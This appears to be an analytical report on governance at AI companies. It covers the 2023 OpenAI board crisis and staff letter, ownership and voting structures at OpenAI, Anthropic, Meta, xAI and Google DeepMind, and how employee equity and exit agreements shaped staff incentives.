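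Several witnesses had money at stake. Sutskever valued his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These interests make his criticism of Altman more credible, because a witness who wanted to protect his fortune would have softened it. But they give us less reason to rely on his statement that he wasn't worried about his equity the weekend he began to waver.

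The directors may have had good reason to distrust Altman and still have treated him unfairly. A person accused of lying can often explain one or two of the incidents, and the directors gave him no chance to try. They had a reason to keep the plan to dismiss him secret, since he could have rallied staff and investors before the vote. But he could still do so once the vote was public, and by then the directors had to defend accusations that nobody had tested.

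### Why almost everyone signed

Money is the most obvious explanation for the letter, though it can hardly account for every signature. Investors valued OpenAI at as much as $90 billion, many employees held equity, and a pending share sale would have let them turn some of it into cash. They would lose that if the company collapsed. Their salaries were much safer, since Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined him. But 747 of 770 employees signed, and they must have included recent hires with little equity to protect.

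Many employees were also loyal to Altman. Hundreds posted hearts online in his support, and many repeated the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Platformer judged him too popular for the board to have won a fight with him, even if it had explained its decision better. But loyalty alone cannot explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the staff letter, since together they had supplied most of the evidence against him.

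Three signatories have explained under oath why they backed his return, and all three said they feared for the company. Sutskever's reason appears above. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Her testimony shows that an employee could sign the letter because she wanted more caution, even though it brought down the board, which was the more cautious body.

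This fear was partly self-reinforcing. OpenAI was in danger mainly because its staff might leave, and in the letter they threatened to do so. An employee who expected most of her colleagues to go to Microsoft had reason to sign even if she thought the directors had a point, because she could no longer save the old arrangement by staying. Her signature then made collapse look more likely to the next person. In terms of Granovetter's model, fear of collapse lowered people's thresholds for signing as the number of signatures rose.

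The signatories complained that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had jeopardised their work, and that the board had replaced Murati within two days. These complaints were reasonable, and WilmerHale later agreed with several of them. But people angry about a bad process would normally ask for an explanation or an inquiry, and the signatories went much further. It probably mattered more that the directors had given employees who suspected they were right no incident to cite to colleagues who thought they were wrong.

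We know least about peer pressure. By Monday afternoon less than 5% of staff had not signed, and senior managers had signed first. Holding out must have been uncomfortable, and staff reportedly put direct pressure on Sutskever to switch sides. But no one has published the order in which people signed, or a survey of those who did not.

I put most weight on the fear that the company would collapse, because it is the only motive that witnesses have described under oath and it could move people who disagreed about Altman. But witnesses may have favoured this explanation because saving the company is a more flattering motive than saving one's shares, and for most employees both motives supported the same choice. Microsoft's offer strengthened nearly all of these motives because it made a mass departure believable and meant that employees would lose little by leaving.

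### Which features of the board mattered

The board's small size made the dismissal possible. If the board had filled its vacancies with two people friendly to Altman, the required majority would have risen from four to five, and he would probably have kept his job that November, because only four directors voted against him. Size had less effect on what followed. A board of twelve that acted with as little preparation would have faced much the same staff letter, although one of its members might have anticipated it.

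Having insiders on the board both helped and hindered the independent directors. Without Sutskever, they would have had neither his memo nor a fourth vote. But he worked every day among people who wanted Altman back, and he gave way within three days. Having Altman and Brockman on the board also encouraged secrecy, because the others could not discuss the matter at an ordinary board meeting without alerting both men. If the chief executive had been the only insider on the board, the independent directors could have routinely met without him and might have investigated for longer, though they would still have needed someone inside the company to tell them what to look for.

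This dependence on management for information affected both the board's decision and its ability to defend it. The directors learned of important events late or by accident, and most of the evidence they received came from Murati, the executive they then promoted to Altman's job. They could not easily publish it without exposing her, and she did not offer to come forward. Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. If the directors had had a single incident they had checked for themselves, they could have explained why they dismissed Altman. Some employees would then have hesitated, though probably too few to stop the letter.

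The lack of a committed successor did more damage. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could legitimise its decision, and did not see that her own support would legitimise it. Within three days OpenAI had its third chief executive, and Murati, the second, was organising Altman's return. If Murati had told staff on Friday that she had raised some of the concerns herself and would stay, the executives would have been divided from the start. Of all the changes considered here, this one seems the most likely to have altered the outcome.

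A prepared explanation might have helped her do that. WilmerHale found the board's statement accurate, but it was too vague to persuade anyone who trusted Altman. Other people guessed at the reasons, and by Sunday a director, an executive and the new chief executive had given inconsistent accounts. Platformer thought better communication would have made no difference. That may be true of employees who were devoted to Altman, but it is less convincing for people like Campbell, who cared about safety and signed because they saw no better option.

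Microsoft, the main funder, had no seat on the board and no warning. A voting director from Microsoft would almost certainly have opposed the dismissal, and even an observer could have alerted Altman. A seat might therefore have prevented the attempt, or led to a negotiated change such as a new chair or a formal warning. It would not have weakened Microsoft's bargaining power once a conflict had begun, because that came from its money, its computers and its ability to hire. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that Nadella forced the board's hand by guaranteeing jobs to all OpenAI staff, and no change in the board's membership would have stopped him from doing so.

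### Remedies and objections

OpenAI responded by making its board more experienced. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also created board committees, tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Directors with this background are less likely to dismiss a chief executive without a plan, but they may also be less likely to notice a danger. Campbell, who left at the end of 2024 as OpenAI dissolved her team, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

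Another remedy is to give directors access to staff. Independent directors might meet the heads of safety, research and legal affairs every few months with no other manager in the room. Such meetings would have let OpenAI's directors ask Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. Regular meetings also protect those who attend, because a scheduled conversation is harder to treat as a plot. The main objection is that a chief executive will struggle to lead people who can appeal to the board, and that ambitious executives may use the meetings against their rivals. Directors would have to check any complaint they heard this way with others before acting on it. Access also does not make people repeat in public what they have said in private, as the board found with Murati.

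Independent directors could also hire their own lawyers, who would answer to them and not to management. These lawyers could test the evidence, hear the accused executive and make sure that the vote was valid. (Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly asked whether the November meeting had been legal.) The old board had advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed, so outside advice does not guarantee a careful process. An inquiry also takes time. WilmerHale needed three months, and Altman would have heard about an inquiry on that scale long before it ended. A narrower one, limited to the GPT-4 Turbo episode and the four or five people who knew about it, might have taken a week. Even that could have leaked, and cautious lawyers might have advised the directors to say as little in public as they did.

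Internal audit is the most systematic of these proposals. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules and report to a committee of the board. To protect them from pressure, the committee, rather than the chief executive, appoints the head of the audit team and sets its budget. At an AI company, auditors could compare every release with the record of its safety review and tell the directors about any model released without one. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the directors would then have had a document to rely on instead of one executive's account of what another had told her.

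Critics can fairly object that auditors find broken rules more easily than dishonesty. If a rule is unclear about which models need a review, a complete file will not show whether Altman misled Murati about the rule. Auditors also need enough technical knowledge to tell a serious safety test from a superficial one, and people with that knowledge usually want to build or study models. Since auditors are employees, they may also hold the same equity as their colleagues and fear the same collapse. A company could pay them only in cash instead of giving them equity, but they might still fear its collapse.

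## Ownership: who can overrule whom

OpenAI's directors had legal power over management in November 2023, but it was not enough for them to prevail. AI companies now assign that power in four main ways. A charitable foundation oversees OpenAI. At Anthropic, a trust appoints most of the board, and the founders control most other votes. Meta and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, each have a single controlling founder. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary, so its parent company can overrule its leaders on anything.

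When a researcher objects to a release, it matters whether anyone above the chief executive can act on the objection, and whether management can remove whoever does.

| | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Who can remove the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Management, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation's directors choose their own successors; state attorneys general can go to court |
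| **Anthropic** | A majority of the board | Management or a majority of the board | The trustees choose their own successors; on one reading, founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust |
| **Meta and xAI** | In practice, only the founder | Management, and ultimately the founder | The founder, whose votes elect the board |
| **Google DeepMind** | The management of Alphabet, Google's parent | DeepMind's or Alphabet's management | DeepMind has no overseer of its own |

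### A foundation above the company

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. Its nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation kept about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it controls OpenAI Group through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Under the terms they accepted, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group's directors must also decide safety and security questions by the mission alone. On paper, they have less freedom to favour profit than Anthropic's directors, because an ordinary public benefit corporation only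 has to balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation could replace OpenAI Group directors who refused to dismiss a chief executive. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board only as an observer. A serious disagreement would therefore be more likely to divide the directors from one another, as in 2023, than to set one board against the other.

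The agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the officials to modify the agreement. The Foundation's powers would then depend partly on whether two elected officials were willing to refuse.

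### Anthropic's five classes of share

WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026) confirmed that the company had listed, so the structure in its prospectus is now in force. The cover of Anthropic's 26 October S-1 lists five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
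| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

General votes are those on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' share has no fixed number of votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, its weight adjusts for each vote so that it always comes to 50.1%. If the Class A shares carry A votes, the founders' share carries F votes, where

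F / (F + A) = 0.501, so F ≈ 1.004 × A

If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion. If the company then issues another 5 billion Class A shares, the founders' share carries about 15.06 billion.

The founders can also give away their wealth without giving up control. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calculates that each would keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%. For now, each also owns between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express, and can vote them freely. When the founders agree, they therefore have more than 50.1% of the vote.

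The founders' control was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter, compares the seven drafts of the S-1 that Anthropic made public. In the first draft, the founders had no special share and the trust held control. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic thus gave its founders a power that the trust does not have.

### How the founders vote

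Each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share. The members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can direct the share, although Libnanews notes that some decisions need a larger majority. The chief executive therefore cannot use the 50.1% on his own.

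If the founders cannot reach a majority, the votes attached to their share are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to keep a director, three want to replace her, and the seventh abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are for keeping her, 60% of the founders' votes also count for keeping her, so the investors decide the outcome. A founder who breaks with the others may therefore hand the decision to the investors whose influence the share was meant to limit. A founder who wanted more caution than the rest would have to consider whether those investors were likely to agree.

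This rule gives the founders a reason to settle disagreements in private and then vote together, but it can't explain why they have stayed together so far. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the founders as united for five years, and they had already left OpenAI together in 2020, long before the share existed.

The founders' control can also end. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share goes away after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Libnanews adds that those 90 days only start a further 450-day period, after which the company takes the share back without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide general votes, while the trust would keep its right to choose most directors. Investors still could not replace the whole board quickly. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would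 from then on serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year.

### Seven seats and two vacancies

In October 2026 Anthropic had one vacancy on its board and another on the trust, which makes accounts of its board easy to confuse.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled. Lichtenberg names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. In a dispute over a dangerous model, the trustees would probably depend on Anthropic's own researchers to explain the danger, much as OpenAI's directors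 depended on Murati.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes who held them before the listing. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and, by inference, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest. So the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but had chosen only three of the six in office.

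The company's certificate of incorporation at the time also allowed the chief executive to break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Loops expected another amendment before the listing, so this rule may have changed. On the day of the listing, The Tech Portal again reported that the trust elects four of seven directors, which confirms the number of seats but not whether anyone had filled the empty one.

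The listing did change who fills the other three seats. Razavi's seat once gave investors their own representative, but its holder now needs the founders' support.

The trust can stop company decisions only through its directors, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop them. loops writes that the company must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and presumes that this gives the trust's directors time to object.

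### Counting votes against a release

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model, Dario and Daniela Amodei both favour the release, and some directors want to stop it. If the managers can release the model without asking the board, the directors who object need a majority to order them to wait.

When all seven board seats are filled, four votes can stop a release. The trust's four directors can do this alone, or three of them can do it with the director in Razavi's seat. If one of the trust's seats is empty, its three remaining directors can only tie the vote at three to three without Razavi. The order to stop the release then fails, and if the old tie-breaking rule still applies, the chief executive can decide in favour of release. Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Razavi would therefore all have to vote against the Amodeis to stop it.

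Filling one empty seat can more than double the board's chance of stopping the release. Suppose each director outside the management has a 70% chance of opposing it, independently of the others. With four such directors, all of whom must agree, the chance of stopping it is 0.7⁴, or 24%. With a fifth, any four are enough, and the chance rises to 53%. Real directors influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a trust that wants to use its majority should fill its seats before a crisis.

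The trust can also replace one of its own directors who sides with management. This takes time, so the threat of replacement would be more useful before a long training run or a release planned months ahead.

Dismissing Dario Amodei as chief executive would take the same four votes. But he would remain a director unless the stockholders removed him, and the founders control that vote. His successor would report to a board that included Amodei, with his sister as chair. Altman came back in 2023 after losing both his job and his board seat, and Amodei would be in a stronger position to return.

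The same rules can protect cautious managers, because public investors who object to a delayed model can sell their shares but cannot vote out the chief executive. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its mission. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

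Suppliers and creditors could put more pressure on him. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion from the share sale. Together, these sums would cover the next year's commitments three times over but less than a quarter of the total. Anthropic could therefore probably afford to hold back one model for several months, but a halt of several years would force it to renegotiate with its suppliers, regardless of who held the votes.

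### Overruling the trust

Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

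Loops found no power to dissolve the trust without its consent in the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities in several classes of stock. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was private. A voting agreement, also private, might oblige the trust to choose its directors in a particular way.

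Mowshowitz instead concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The share classes suggest how this would work. The founders hold the Class F share, and Class E gives other employees a vote on a few matters. If those matters include changing the trust's powers, a change would need the votes of both the founders and enough employees.

This is a reconstruction, and the outcome depends heavily on the majority required. Suppose 4,000 employees have equal votes. If a bare majority is enough, 2,001 of them can help the founders defeat the trust, but 1,001 can protect it if the change needs three quarters of the vote.

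On this reading, Anthropic's staff would have a vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023, when they could stop their board only by threatening to leave. Employees who sided with the founders could vote the trust down without putting the company at risk, which would make it much easier for them to close ranks, and those who sided with the trust could vote to protect it without resigning. A secret ballot would also be better evidence of what staff believed than a public letter, because nobody would need to worry about a missing signature.

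The trustees would presumably think about this vote before starting a confrontation, and if they expected to lose it, they might never use their power over the board. The founders would face the same problem if they moved against trustees whom the staff respected. The outcome would then depend on the views of a few thousand employees, most of whom own shares in the company.

### When guardians provoke a revolt

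In a paper that Fortune discussed, Fried and his co-author Reiter raise a more general objection to bodies of this kind. They argue that if the guardians of a company's mission use their authority against the people who supply its money and skills, those people can revolt, and the settlement may leave the guardians weaker and the mission worse off than before.

The main case is OpenAI in 2023, and the comparison is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. The following year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. The independent board sued and later settled, but it no longer had any say over the business, and the sales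 continued.

The comparison shows how an owner with money can bypass a board meant to protect the company's mission, but staff played different roles in the two revolts. Ben & Jerry's owner acted against the board without needing staff to threaten to leave, whereas at OpenAI the staff's threat decided the outcome. The stakes also differ, since Toner reportedly said that OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with its mission, which nobody could sensibly say of Ben & Jerry's.

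Defenders of mission guardians argue that ordinary directors answer to stockholders, who profit from a release but bear only a small part of any harm to the rest of the world. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the company's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted experts in AI and ethics to choose most of the board. The lawyers were defending their own work, so their confidence in it is weak evidence that it will hold under pressure. But the design deals with part of the problem that Fried and Reiter describe. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's share of the board was to grow over time, so the trustees could choose directors and learn how the company worked before their appointees held a majority.

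A guardian may also influence decisions without using its power. If Amodei expects the trust's directors to oppose a risky release, he may test the model for another month and never put the question to them. Outsiders would see only a later release date, so we can't tell how often this happens.

The harm from a guardian's defeat also depends on how much protection it would otherwise have provided. If OpenAI's old board would never have dared to overrule management, its defeat did very little harm to the mission, because a power that nobody will use offers almost no protection. Fried and Reiter's argument is more convincing if the directors could have waited and used their authority later, over a model they knew to be dangerous, when they would have had better evidence and perhaps more support from staff.

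Staff probably also react more strongly to larger interventions. Dismissing a popular chief executive made employees fear for the whole company. An order to delay one model by three months would mean a missed deadline and some lost revenue, and few would resign over that. OpenAI's safety committee has this narrower kind of power. It could still provoke a revolt if it stopped one release after another, but it can act without making staff choose between their leader and their board.

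Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic the better model, though they don't think it has resolved the underlying conflict. Fortune emphasises that Anthropic's investors could vote to end its trust, while OpenAI's investors had no such power over its nonprofit. This right may prevent a destructive fight, because the losing side can call a vote instead of threatening to wreck the company. But it also weakens the trust most in the cases that matter most, when caution is expensive and a large majority of investors wants to end the trust.

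### Control by one founder

At Meta, neither the directors nor the other shareholders can overrule Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the votes with less than a fifth of the equity. If he opposed a proposal for stricter safety testing, it would fail even with 90% of the other votes, because those make up only about 36% of the total. Meta's directors can advise Zuckerberg or resign, but if they tried to dismiss him, he could vote them out.

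In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. For years it had resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. A board able to overrule the founder might have made the same mistake, but the activists would have had someone else to persuade.

Unlike Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg normally loses votes when he sells or gives away his supervoting shares. On 21 October Meta announced a plan to give stockholders one new, non-voting share for each share they own. Zuckerberg could then sell all his new shares, halving his economic stake but keeping every vote. A stockholder challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery within a week. Legal 500's newsletter expects Meta to fare better than the internet company Cloudflare because Zuckerberg already has his votes under Meta's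 charter, whereas Cloudflare's founders tried to add this kind of control seven years after listing.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Musk has similar control of xAI through his rocket company SpaceX, which took xAI over in February 2026 and went public in June. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power with Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it among seven people. An xAI executive who thinks a model is unsafe can try to convince Musk, but has no independent body to turn to if he refuses.

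When nobody can dismiss a founder, employees will rarely have to rally to save him, as OpenAI's staff did for Sam Altman in 2023. They may be just as loyal, or just as unhappy, but no public event would show it.

### Does concentrated control drive people out?

People who object to a decision but have no chance of changing it have less reason to stay and argue, so we might expect disagreements at founder-controlled companies to end with people leaving more often than elsewhere.

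xAI appears to confirm this. Musk started it in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Six of the twelve had left by mid-February 2026, and by the end of March the press was reporting that only Musk remained. OpenAI, under its nonprofit board, took almost nine years to lose eight of its eleven founders. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there.

But few of the xAI founders publicly complained about Musk's control or about safety. Greg Yang stepped back because of Lyme disease. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. His exit was the most closely connected to safety, but he spoke warmly of Musk. Several others left around the time of the merger with SpaceX, when Musk was reorganising xAI. He said the reorganisation had meant parting with some people, so some of these founders may have been pushed out. Rivals were also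 offering AI researchers very large sums, and those who had become rich could afford to leave for any reason.

This report counts a founder's departure as a split only if the founder openly opposed the company's course. The xAI exits are good evidence that people did not stay long, but weak evidence that they left because Musk had overruled them. The evidence would be stronger if several founders had said that they opposed a decision, tried to change it and were refused.

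Google DeepMind's leaders lost a dispute with Google about control. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. For years afterwards, its founders negotiated for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not think one corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google owned all the shares and supplied the money and computers, so the founders had little leverage beyond their ability to leave. According to press reports, Google had ended the talks by the spring of 2021.

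Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, moved to another job at Google in 2019, before the talks ended, and left Google in 2022. The other two, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, stayed. Google controlled DeepMind as completely as Musk controlled xAI, but the dispute did not lead to a mass departure or an open break. Hassabis had reason to stay because few other employers could have given him as much computing power or as much influence over how Google used it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put him in charge of the combined lab.

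## Pay, share sales and exit agreements

Employees who can't overrule management can still object or leave, but at an AI company either choice can cost them millions of dollars, because most of their pay may be equity. OpenAI's technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year in late 2023, about a third of it in cash, according to Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra. Two years later, The Wall Street Journal put the company's average equity pay at about $1.5 million per employee.

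### What employees own and when they can lose it

An employee who leaves loses her unvested equity, so leaving costs her more when the company's valuation rises, even if her contract stays the same. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, and the company listed at $83 in November 2026. Suppose an employee received $1 million of shares at the March 2025 price, vesting evenly over four years. At the listing price twenty months later, they would have been worth $14.8 million, with 28/48 still unvested. Leaving then would have cost her about $8.6 million.

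Anthropic grants its staff restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. Most holders must work for four years to earn all of their units, which also depended on the company going public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. If Anthropic had gone public on 30 June 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of the units' cost at once and $23.7 billion over the following years. By this measure, staff still had to earn almost nine-tenths of their units. The figures are based on the units' value when granted and exclude shares that employees already owned.

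New recruits often face a *cliff*, a minimum period before any equity vests. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before the end of his. OpenAI shortened its cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to The Wall Street Journal, so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested. Under those terms Coxon would have left with some shares, but he would have lost his best answer to doubts about his motives, that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gave him some financial security. His warning covered the whole industry, including OpenAI, though a suspicious reader might say that this equity gave him an interest in a rival.

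### The share sale of November 2023

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, employees were weeks away from selling some of their equity. Fortune (2023) had reported in October that the company was negotiating a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion. This was about three times its valuation in April, according to HRKatha. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led the buyers, who planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other investors, according to The Information. OpenAI would receive none of the money because it was not issuing new equity.

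Former employees could sell too. Clark, Holmes and Victor (*OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*) spoke to three who had planned to. By the Saturday after the dismissal, they expected either no sale or a lower price. Reuters also reported the risk that weekend, in *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023), so employees had good reason to think the sale might fail when they were signing the staff letter on Monday.

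The dismissal only delayed the sale, which resumed as soon as Altman returned. Staff got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to take part. By mid-February OpenAI had completed the sale at the planned valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

Many of the roughly 770 employees may have had no shares they could sell. In a later sale, employees who had joined after the launch of ChatGPT had to hold their equity for two years before selling, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. If a similar rule applied in 2023, employees who had joined after November 2021 could not have taken part, although they still had a financial interest in the share price.

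Some employees later admitted to financial motives. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff. One said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and expected to lose money by moving there. Insiders said that employees would have left OpenAI, but that many would have preferred to join other start-ups.

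These accounts are anonymous and second-hand, and a few people cannot represent more than 700. But the admissions are at least believable, because admitting to greed does not improve anyone's reputation.

### What one employee stood to lose

Asplund estimates that an engineer who had worked at OpenAI for two years had about $8 million of equity available to sell at the $86 billion valuation. She could hardly have sold all of it, because 770 employees selling that much would have needed $6.2 billion from buyers, who planned to spend about $1 billion. If employees alone had shared that $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million.

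| | Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | Altman stays away, the valuation halves and there is no sale | OpenAI collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash from the sale** | $1.3 million | $0 | $0 |
| **Vested equity she keeps** | $6.7 million | $4 million | $0 |
| **Unvested equity** | $8 million | $4 million | $0 |
| **Total** | $16 million | $8 million | $0 |

Suppose she thinks the two bad outcomes are equally likely without Altman. Her expected total is then $4 million, so his return is worth $12 million to her. If her signature raises the chance of his return by 0.1 percentage points, signing is worth $12,000. She risked little by signing, because senior managers had signed first. On these figures, she would sign for financial reasons alone, whatever she thought of Altman.

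The cash from the sale is only about a tenth of the $12 million, so the threat to the valuation mattered far more. But an employee who wanted to buy a house that winter might have cared most about the cash.

The result depends heavily on what she expects to happen without Altman. If she thinks OpenAI would recover under a new chief executive and hold the sale a few months later, she expects to lose almost nothing and has no financial reason to sign. Any compensation from Microsoft for lost equity would also make his return less valuable to her.

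### OpenAI's exit papers

Six months later, in May 2024, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* revealed that OpenAI had also used equity to discourage former employees from criticising it. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement that contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and barred them from revealing that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity.

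Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and an employee who turns it down is no worse off. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, however, staff who refused risked losing pay they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. The New York Times later reported that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and that he expected to lose it. He gained only the freedom to speak, without knowing whether speaking would change anything. Very few people would accept that exchange, so we can infer little about what others thought of the company from their decision to sign.

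The secrecy clause made it harder for departing staff to act together. Someone who had signed could not safely tell former colleagues about it, so each person had to decide without knowing how many others objected to the terms. The clause did not bind anyone who refused to sign, so Kokotajlo could confirm publicly what he had given up.

On 18 May, the day after Piper's article, Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should never have been in the exit papers, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it. He added that the company had been correcting its standard exit papers for about a month.

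Piper then published some of the documents in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*. According to a termination letter, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The founding documents of the entity that managed staff equity gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or exclude those employees from share sales. Altman had signed these documents in April 2023, formally approving the power that he later said he knew nothing about. This doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign long documents that they haven't read closely.

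Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. Even if Altman was right that the company had never taken anyone's equity back, the threat could have kept an unknown number of people silent for years.

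OpenAI could also apply pressure less visibly, through its control over share sales. Equity in a private company is worth little to someone who can't sell it, and OpenAI decided who could sell and how much. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in some sales former employees could sell at most $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then promised to treat both groups the same.

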